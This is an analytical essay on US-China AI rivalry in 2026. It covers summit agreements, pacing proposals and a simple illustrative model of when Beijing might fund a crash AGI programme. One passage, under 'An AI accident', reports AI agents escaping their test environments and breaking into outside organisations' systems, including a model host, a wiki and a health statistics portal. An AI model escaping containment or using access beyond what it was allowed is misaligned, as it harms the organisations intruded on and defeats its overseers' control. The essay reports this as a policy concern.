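From July 2026 some of the most outspoken people in American AI argued for restraint. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) Amodei proposed laws that would let the government block risky training and make a laboratory wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

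In September, China publicly dismissed the American executives' talk of losing control as "fearmongering". Beijing had good reasons to be suspicious of their offer to slow down, especially coming from Amodei. He had long called for tighter chip controls, and warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. In a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a group of democracies should build AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Authoritarian countries could then share the benefits if they became more democratic, or face a stronger, AI-equipped military. A Chinese official who had read that essay might well see Amodei's call for pacing as a way to protect an American lead.

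The American government did not join in either. On the day he received Xi at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". *'Under human control'* (2026), in The Business Times, took this as a sign that he would go on opposing guardrails. Sacks, still an adviser to the president, called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they cover. Beijing therefore saw worried executives and a president who disagreed with them.

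Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive who spent years working in China, told CFR that one of the biggest misunderstandings about American and Chinese AI is the belief that China would keep going if America slowed down. The events of 2026 cannot show whether he is right, because American companies kept building even as they called for pacing. Their Chinese competitors also kept building, and Zhipu and Alibaba announced expansion plans that September.

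### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December: in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. AI was prominent at the last two meetings, and the two governments described the results differently.

Chinese and American officials prepared the September agreement during trade consultations the weekend before. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the consultations candid and constructive. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, focused on setting up a channel for AI emergencies.

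At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times reported that this was the first time the two countries' leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Two days later, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents.

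The White House called the new dialogue between the two countries the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", described the new communication channel as one for "SI incidents", and said that the leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel, oppose tolls* (2026). China's State Council kept the word "AI" throughout, according to a comparison of the two texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The texts are almost identical in substance, and neither government explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The Korea Times thought that the "next exchange", due in November, probably meant the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen.

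The accounts of that meeting, on 19 November, differ more. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it always under human control. The article doesn't mention military AI or report any reply from Trump on the subject. Bessent described an agreement about weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC that both leaders wanted people involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader deal on "minimum guardrails", a phrase that appears in neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's. Trump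 also warned at the talks that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

If Bessent's version is right, the promise barely constrains Beijing. The Party already insists on human control of its army, and in Lima in November 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. An agreement to keep people in charge of weapons also leaves both countries free to build the most capable AI they can. Bessent said the deal had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories had to stay ahead of "dangerous" Chinese models.

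Washington tightened its chip restrictions on the Monday of the week Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen. Xi still promoted AI cooperation on the eve of the meeting, as Stan (2026) reports in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, and repeated his September message about human control. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the chip disputes stayed unresolved.

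Bessent also said that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it could legally buy, because it was trying to build up its own chip industry. He may have wanted to play down the sales, since Nvidia was facing a scandal over its former chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a Chinese national. Rhodium Group attributes part of the rise in Chinese spending that year to easier access to the H200. But if orders really were low, Beijing was giving up computing power in the short term to become more self-reliant. A government that thought it was in a sprint to AGI would probably have bought every chip it could.

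### The responses side by side

| American move | Date | What followed in China | Money or words | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's call for a Manhattan Project | November 2024 | DeepSeek's R1, already under way | Nothing traceable to the call | Steady course, weakly |
| Stargate | January 2025 | Bank financing, Alibaba's pledge, Xi's study session | Money, but R1 explains it at least as well | Reactive or self-starting |
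| AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Governance proposals, then AI+ | Mostly words; AI+ was already in preparation | Steady course |
| Genesis Mission | November 2025 | Five-year plan, outlined a month before the mission | Money, but mostly planned earlier | Steady course |
| Strongest models of 2026 | From spring | Companies pursue self-improvement; government agrees to talks | Company money, official words | Reactive, for companies |
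| Employees' letter and Amodei's calls | July to November 2026 | "Fearmongering", then Xi's stress on human control | Words | Any of the three |
| Washington summit | September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Words | Reactive or steady course |
| Shenzhen summit and new chip limits | November 2026 | More talk of human control; companies turn to Chinese chips | Words from the state, money from companies | Steady course for the state |

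Beijing responded publicly to American moves, sometimes within days, but its spending depended more on China's own plans and results and on the supply of chips. This pattern counts against the view that China matches each American escalation. It doesn't rule out that China would react in kind only to a larger American move, because none of the American moves in these two years was a funded state project to build AGI.

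The pattern also counts against the strongest form of the self-starting view, that China is already running an all-out programme. A leadership doing so would have wanted the H200s and gained little from publishing an essay on the dangers of an intelligence explosion. It might have rejected the chips and published the essay for cover, but almost any behaviour could be explained that way.

### Why these tests are rough

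American cues tended to arrive close together and contradict each other. Xi and Biden met in Lima three days before the commission called for a race. In September 2026 Amodei asked for a slowdown and Trump refused one, and in November new chip limits and a friendly summit came within four days of each other. Nobody outside the leadership can tell which of these cues Xi noticed or believed.

Another difficulty is that Chinese responses can be slow. Reagan's Star Wars speech set off a debate in China that lasted nearly three years before Deng approved the 863 programme, and China's 2017 AI plan came out sixteen months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. By December 2026, less than two years had passed since Stargate and about one since the Genesis Mission. A Chinese programme that took as long to arrange as 863 would not appear until late 2027 or 2028.

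The response could also be secret. The lithography laboratory in Shenzhen had finished its prototype months before Reuters described it. If Stargate or Claude Mythos had persuaded Xi to order a similar secret project for AGI, the table above would look much the same, although the large number of chips required might have revealed the project by now.

The restraint cues are the least informative because they were only statements. Beijing has never seen the American government cancel a large AI project, or an American laboratory stop building, for fear of a race, so how it would respond to either step is unknown. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

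## What would make a crash programme worth it to Beijing

No American move since 2024 has visibly set off a Chinese crash programme for AGI. A stronger move might, and so might an event inside China. How likely either is to do so depends partly on what China would lose by waiting and how sure its leaders would have to be before they funded the attempt.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950, is a situation in which one state's efforts to be safer make another feel less safe and respond in kind. This can happen even if neither side wants a conflict. If Washington built AGI only because it feared China, Chinese leaders would still see a rival acquiring something dangerous, and Washington would see any programme they started in response as proof that its fear was justified.

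Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued in 1978 that the dilemma is most severe when attack is easier than defence and outsiders can't tell which one a country is preparing for. AI makes this very hard to tell. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that AI's civilian and military uses are often identical, so inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets to learn what it was building.

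Beijing can learn from an American cue that its rival is racing and, if the cue is a working system, that the goal is attainable. Gwern thinks that after an American victory, other countries would at once know that AGI was possible and know more about how to build it, and would feel they had to copy it before it was too late. He imagines Xi realising his mistake and declaring a national emergency. On this account, the real race starts only after the Americans have won the first one, and their lead is a year or two at most.

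### A simple model

The following formula is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose Beijing launches a crash programme if

p[q(1 − f)L + (1 − q)V] > K

where

- p is Beijing's belief, as a probability, that decisive AI is near
- q is the chance, as Beijing sees it, that the United States is racing for it
- f is the chance that China could catch up later without a crash effort
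- L is China's loss if the United States wins and China cannot catch up
- V is the gain from being first when the United States is not racing
- K is the cost of the programme, including everything else Beijing would have to give up.

The term q(1 − f)L is the loss a programme would avert, and (1 − q)V is the prize it might win. Both count only if decisive AI is near, so p multiplies both. Let L be 100, V be 30 and K be 10. L is larger than V on the assumption that China's leaders fear being dominated more than they want to dominate.

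| Case | p | q | f | Value | Launch? | View it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No strong cue | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 7.6 | No | Reactive |
| Strong cue | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 13.2 | Yes | Reactive |
| Strong belief, no strong cue | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 15.2 | Yes | Self-starting |
| Strong cue, easy to catch up | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 4.2 | No | Steady course |

Without a strong cue, q is 0.2, so the averted loss is 0.2 × 0.7 × 100, or 14, and the prize is 0.8 × 30, or 24. Their sum, 38, multiplied by p is 7.6, which is less than the programme costs. When q rises to 0.9, the averted loss grows to 63 and the prize shrinks to 3, so the value is 13.2 and Beijing launches. The decision changes at q = 0.5. This case fits the reactive view, because the American cue determines whether Beijing launches.

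On the self-starting view, Beijing already puts the chance of decisive AI at 40 percent, and a crash programme is worth 15.2 to it even though it thinks America is probably not racing. If China has an 80 percent chance of catching up later, a crash programme is worth only 4.2 even if America is almost certainly racing, so Beijing keeps to its steady course.

A government can also stay on a steady course because it doubts AGI. With p at 0.1 and f back at 0.3, a strong cue gives a value of only 6.6. From outside, this government looks much like one that expects to copy AGI, but one impressive result might be enough to change its mind, while the other would have to find that it could no longer follow.

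If Beijing is confident enough of catching up (f above 0.7), an American race makes a Chinese programme less attractive. At f = 0.8, the programme's value falls from 5.6 to 4.2 as q rises from 0.2 to 0.9, because a follower with a good chance of copying the result would rather let the Americans pay for the experiments.

Cues that raise p can also affect Beijing's decision differently from cues that raise q. If a working system raises p from 0.2 to 0.3 and q stays at 0.2, the value becomes 11.4 and Beijing launches. If a belligerent speech instead raises q from 0.2 to 0.4 and p stays at 0.2, the value is 9.2 and Beijing doesn't launch. Other numbers would give other results, but p multiplies the whole bracket, so belief in the technology strongly affects the value in any version.

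The formula's biggest simplification is to treat the programme as certain to succeed. If it had only an even chance, the 13.2 in the strong-cue case would fall to 6.6, well below the cost. The risk of failure is serious for China, since Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one. The formula also leaves out every option between a crash programme and none. China might try to stop an American project instead of matching it. In a passage quoted by Slashdot, *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by former Google head Eric Schmidt and two co-authors, warns against assuming that rivals would accept a lasting imbalance.

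### The case for following

Most of the argument that China would wait comes from Steve Hsu's impressions, as Gwern relays them in Obsolete. By that account, Chinese science rewards incremental, easily cited work and discourages daring leaps. But China does excellent follow-up work and can invest on a large scale once the government sets a clear target and gives the orders, so the argument is that it should let somebody else find the target. Gwern compares this plan to the Chinese carmaker BYD following Tesla, with Westerners getting the place in history and Chinese companies making the money.

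Hsu himself, however, denies that China avoids big breakthroughs, and says that it pursues obvious opportunities, including AI, in a coordinated way. He says government and industry plan together to stay at the frontier, including on AGI, and that he found people confident China would not fall far behind. In the model's terms, this means f is high because China works to keep it high. A follower of this kind needs large data centres, its own chips and researchers who understand the newest methods, all of which would also be useful in a crash programme.

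Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that it takes AI very seriously but doesn't organise everything around human-level machines. In the same discussion, R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, compared China's cheap open models with its approach to 5G, where it won through common standards, manufacturing and well-timed investment. American companies tell him privately that they are uneasy about Chinese models but will use them because they cost about 5 percent as much. Edelman thinks a country gains power by spreading AI through its economy, so he is less concerned about a delay of a few months at the frontier.

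The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) goes further and treats patience as the better way to win. It argues that the real lessons of the Manhattan Project are the importance of talent and steady research funding, and that China is applying them. If so, China loses little by not launching a crash programme. Following the United States may also be safer. Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese laboratories expect to reuse American solutions to the hard problems of security and alignment, which they see the Americans as already working on. Alignment means making AI do what its developers intend.

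### Could China still catch up?

All of this depends on the trailing country still being able to catch up. According to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the first country to build AGI gains an advantage so large and lasting that the loser never recovers. Both governments could then race even if they knew the technology was unsafe, because each would fear the other's victory more than a shared disaster. The article calls this situation the "suicide region".

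Recursive self-improvement is the usual reason for thinking a lead could become permanent. When people do the research, a rival can catch up by hiring more of them or reading the papers, but as AI takes over, research speed depends increasingly on the number of chips. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The gain is smaller than the advantage in chips because there is a limit to how much research can be done in parallel, but a laboratory that stayed 1.9 times as fast would keep extending its lead.

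A follower also needs access to the leader's work. China developed a hydrogen bomb without the American design, but didn't test it until 1967, almost fifteen years after the United States. Chinese companies are in a similar position when American laboratories keep their best models to themselves. Parrack, however, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" so long as China can steal a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), copy research secrets or train its own models on the answers of American ones. American laboratories are not on track to secure themselves against a foreign state. Better security would lower f, and might give a Chinese leadership that had counted on copying a reason to hurry.

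Matt Sheehan disputes a different part of the case for racing. He told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma is real, meaning each side may do better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. But he doubts that superintelligence would give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 term for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has argued that a China with superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep it permanently subservient. Sheehan says people who work on nuclear security find this very hard to accept.

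James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that a country planning to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike could never rehearse the attack under real conditions. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and add other ways of delivering a bomb. Fearon concludes that even a country with an enormous lead in AGI could not safely invade a nuclear power.

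Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates the question of whether AI could in principle give a superpower such an advantage from whether the United States could get it soon enough to justify a huge investment. He doubts that it could. The United States failed to get its way in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger, and its lead over China is much smaller. He also mentions North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean, whose few inhabitants have Stone Age tools and have driven off nearly everyone who tried to make contact. Modern states could overpower the islanders but would find doing so morally unacceptable.

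If these doubts are right, L is smaller than the racers think. Halving it to 50 cuts the value in the strong-cue case from 13.2 to 6.9, and Beijing no longer launches. But the L in the formula is the loss that China's leaders fear, and nobody has shown that they share Fearon's view. Karl Mueller makes the same point about attacks in the collection, arguing that fear of a disarming first strike might drive a government to act even if such a strike is technically infeasible.

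The fast-follower argument describes China's present behaviour well, but it is less reliable as a forecast because f could drop quickly if American laboratories became more secretive, more secure or much faster. Beijing may not notice the drop until it is too late to do much about it.

### A striking AI result

A dramatic result would mainly raise p, and it could come from a company in either country. But it may impress Beijing less than it would Washington because, in Sheehan's account, China's leaders do not measure each advance against AGI. Jordan Schneider, founder of ChinaTalk, thinks Americans make that comparison partly because science fiction deeply shaped the people who now build AI in the West.

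Edelman doubts that there will be a clear moment when AGI arrives, and thinks one can already argue that some form of it exists. A gradual arrival would make Beijing more likely to stay on its steady course, since it would not have to decide on any particular day. A result in a field that Beijing already follows closely, such as chip design or drug discovery, would probably do more to persuade Beijing than a perfect test score, because Chinese researchers could explain what the result meant.

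The earliest public sign might be a Politburo study session on AI soon after the last one, with a lecturer from a company that builds large language models. Beijing might also commission an academy to study AGI in particular. A later and stronger sign would be official plans that replace "explore" general AI with an instruction to build it by a set date, and name the body responsible.

### A military or cyber shock

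If an American AI system shut down Chinese military networks, or found submarines that China had thought were hidden, both p and L would rise, because Chinese leaders would have seen what the technology could do and that it could hurt China. Miles Brundage, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state might feel an overwhelming need to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

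But China would have cheaper ways to respond than building AGI. Most of the countermeasures on Fearon's list are familiar military work, and each of them reduces L directly. The first visible response to a military shock might well be more warheads, better-hidden submarines and command systems cut off from outside networks. These steps would not be evidence of a crash AI programme, although American analysts might easily mistake them for one.

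A better sign would be a few very large army orders for computing power, which would stand out against the thousands of small contracts of recent years. A halt in publishing could also be a sign. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb. If several of China's best AI researchers stopped publishing in the same few months, and their companies stopped releasing models, outsiders would have good reason to suspect a crash programme.

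### A crisis over Taiwan

A confrontation over Taiwan would change nearly every term, and not all in the same direction. Beijing would be more certain that the United States was an enemy, which would raise q and L. It might also accept sacrifices it would refuse in peacetime, as it did when it decided to build an atomic bomb during the 1955 crisis.

Taiwan's factories make most of the advanced chips that American laboratories use. If a war or blockade stopped them, the American lead in computing power would grow more slowly, and China would have a better chance of catching up later. China would also lose its imported chips and the foreign machines that its companies rent, which would make a crash programme much more expensive. Leaders in a crisis also have little attention to spare. According to Gwern's summary of Hsu, the top leadership was already focused on Taiwan and other worries rather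 than on AGI.

A short crisis would probably send money and engineers to missiles, drones and ammunition. A long hostile standoff afterwards seems more dangerous, because Beijing would have time to plan and no reason to hope for better relations. Signs of a crash programme would be hard to interpret, since a country preparing for war takes over factories and computers for many purposes. Observers would need to find out whether the government was using requisitioned data centres to train one very large model or to do ordinary military work.

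### Plenty of Chinese chips

Chan thinks American export controls are working for now. They limit Chinese laboratories' computing power and make it harder to train models on the American scale. In the model, controls raise the cost, K. If they raised it from 10 to 14, China would not launch even in the strong-cue case, where the value is 13.2. But the controls are also a cue, and the suspicion they create will remain after Chinese factories make enough good chips to bring K back down.

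Cheap chips could even lead Beijing to start a crash programme on its own. If K dropped from 10 to 7, the value of 7.6 without a strong cue would exceed K, and Beijing would launch although nothing had changed in the United States. But more chips also make it easier to keep up without a special effort. If they raised f from 0.3 to 0.5, the value would fall to 6.8, below K, and China would stay on its steady course.

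So Beijing's intentions would show in what the government did with Chinese-made chips, and an announcement that factories had doubled their output would reveal little. If companies went on buying the chips for their own products, little would have changed. If ministries began to allocate them, and Alibaba or Tencent complained of waiting behind a customer they couldn't name, a crash programme would be a likely explanation.

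### Lobbying by the laboratories

According to Transformer, technology leaders, investors and foundations appear to have shaped the Biden administration's belief in a race, including Schmidt and his Special Competitive Studies Project, as did two research organisations, CSET and RAND. By January 2025, Axios's reporters found that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China.

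Chinese laboratories have at least as much reason to tell such a story, because they have less money than their American rivals. The scientists who wrote to Deng in 1986 won funding by citing a foreign threat. Chorzempa notes that some Chinese laboratories already talk about recursive self-improvement on earnings calls. If their founders persuaded the leadership, p would rise without any new action by the United States.

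Two things hold founders back from telling Beijing that AGI will decide the balance of power. Hsu thinks Chinese officials, especially at the top, are less easily taken in by visionaries. And a founder who did convince Beijing would be unlikely to keep control of the work, because the government might pool his chips with his competitors' and put a state institute in charge of all the companies.

The appointment of laboratory founders to national advisory committees would be an early sign of successful lobbying. A large state investment in one or two laboratories would be a much stronger sign, since Beijing has so far preferred to invest in chips.

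### An American national project

A funded American government project to build AGI would raise q more than any other cue. It would also raise p, since governments seldom spend on that scale without believing in the result. One visitor to China asked people what might make Beijing take AGI seriously, and most didn't know. The fastest way anyone suggested was a prominent, state-led American project, especially one that aimed openly at American dominance. Mateusz also thinks such a project might prompt China to launch a matching effort, although as of early 2025 he saw no particular eagerness there to race.

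The United States as a whole has nine times China's computing power, but American companies divide their chips among themselves. Four Chinese laboratories of the size Parrack has in mind could together have slightly more computing power than one leading American laboratory. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power when the United States could not. A Chinese crash programme would therefore have its best chance of success while the American companies remained divided, because an American national project would pool their chips too and leave China much further behind.

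Beijing would then be more frightened and less able to win. Suppose the project raised p to 0.3 and q to 0.9. The value of a Chinese programme would be 19.8, nearly twice its cost. If American pooling also cut China's chance of success to one half, the value would fall to 9.9, and Beijing would narrowly decide against it. It might turn instead to sabotage or diplomacy, or look for a route to AGI that needed fewer chips. People who predict that China would simply copy an American Manhattan Project are probably overlooking its weak starting position in such a race.

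If the United States launched a real project, how long Beijing took to act would be informative. A new central body with authority over companies, or a sudden recall of Chinese researchers from abroad, would be stronger evidence of a crash programme than any foreign ministry statement.

### An AI accident

Parrack lists some of the accidents that American AI caused in 2026. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and got into a non-public portal for Australian health statistics. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents.

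An accident could make Beijing want AGI less, because a machine that its builders cannot control has little value, especially to a party that insists on controlling everything important. In the self-starting case, cutting V from 30 to 10 lowers the value from 15.2 to 8.8, and China does not launch a programme. This fear has far less effect on a government that thinks it is in a race. With q at 0.9, the same cut still leaves a value of 25.6. The Lowy Institute's argument uses the same reasoning.

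An accident in which software breaks out of a laboratory and into other organisations' computers also shows that the software is capable, so p might rise while V fell. The accident would be more dangerous if the victim were a Chinese ministry, since Beijing might not believe that the intrusion was unintended. If American laboratories cannot control their own systems, Chinese companies that plan to reuse American safety work have less to copy.

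The response so far suggests concern but little desire to slow down. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, reports that Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum on 2 December that "development is paramount". He wanted rules to concentrate on making AI trustworthy and opposed restrictions that hold it back "because of one concern or another". His argument for continuing development is consistent with any of the three views. Compulsory testing before Chinese companies could release or train their largest models would be a sign that fear was becoming the stronger motive.

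### An agreement that both sides could check

An agreement would work mainly by lowering q. If Beijing could see that the United States was not racing, its only reason to launch a programme would be the prize. With q at zero and V at 30, Beijing would launch only if it thought the chance of decisive AI was above one in three.

Interest in a deal grew in 2026. Before the Washington summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributed AI's place at the top of the leaders' agenda to concern about catastrophic risks. Agreeing on terms is harder. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Such a threat might get Beijing to negotiate, but it would also give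 Beijing another reason to believe that America means to keep China down.

The other obstacle is checking compliance, which is hard because civilian and military AI overlap. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable through watermarks, distinct hardware or particular safety protocols. This might ease the security dilemma in ordinary military AI, but it would help less with AGI, since a company could build AGI for commercial reasons and the government could take it over afterwards.

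Allowing inspectors into data centres would be the clearest sign that an agreement was genuine. If China refused to admit them, that would be weaker evidence of a secret programme than it might seem, because Beijing has long kept foreigners out of far less important buildings.

### Would Beijing believe in American restraint?

The 2026 calls for pacing got a hostile reception in Chinese state media. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article, reports Chinese experts' reactions. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that companies wanted everyone else to slow down while they kept going. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming lead.

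The Global Times chooses experts who will say this sort of thing, and these two work on telecoms and trade. Their suspicion is still reasonable. Parrack defends pacing to Americans on the ground that the United States has computing power to spare. By pacing he means running frontier research below full speed, for example by capping the computing power that laboratories use for it, while continuing to put AI to work. He calculates that if China spent half its computing power on research and an American laboratory matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much as China left over for running AI in its economy and armed forces. A calculation that may reassure an American senator would make a Chinese official more suspicious.

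Partial belief might not be enough to dissuade Beijing from a programme. Suppose a strong cue has already raised q to 0.9, and American restraint then persuades Beijing to lower it to 0.6. The programme's value falls from 13.2 to 10.8, which is still above its cost.

American restraint can also prompt a Chinese launch if the reason for it is alarming. American executives asked for a slowdown because they thought AI was close to building its own successors. If Beijing believed both the promise to slow down and the reason for it, q would fall to 0.2 but p might rise to 0.3, giving a value of 11.4, and China would launch. If Washington gave a less alarming reason, such as cost or public opposition to data centres, its restraint might be less provocative, but it would not warn Beijing of a danger the two countries share.

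Actions that involve a sacrifice would be more convincing than statements. OpenAI has already paused training and cancelled a release, which Parrack estimates set it back by weeks to months. But it did so because its systems had misbehaved, and its competitors kept working. Limits on American research that Chinese specialists could verify would be stronger evidence. So would an offer to relax some chip controls in return for Chinese limits, because Washington would be giving up part of the advantage that Beijing suspects it of protecting. American politics makes that offer unlikely. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said in September that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China.
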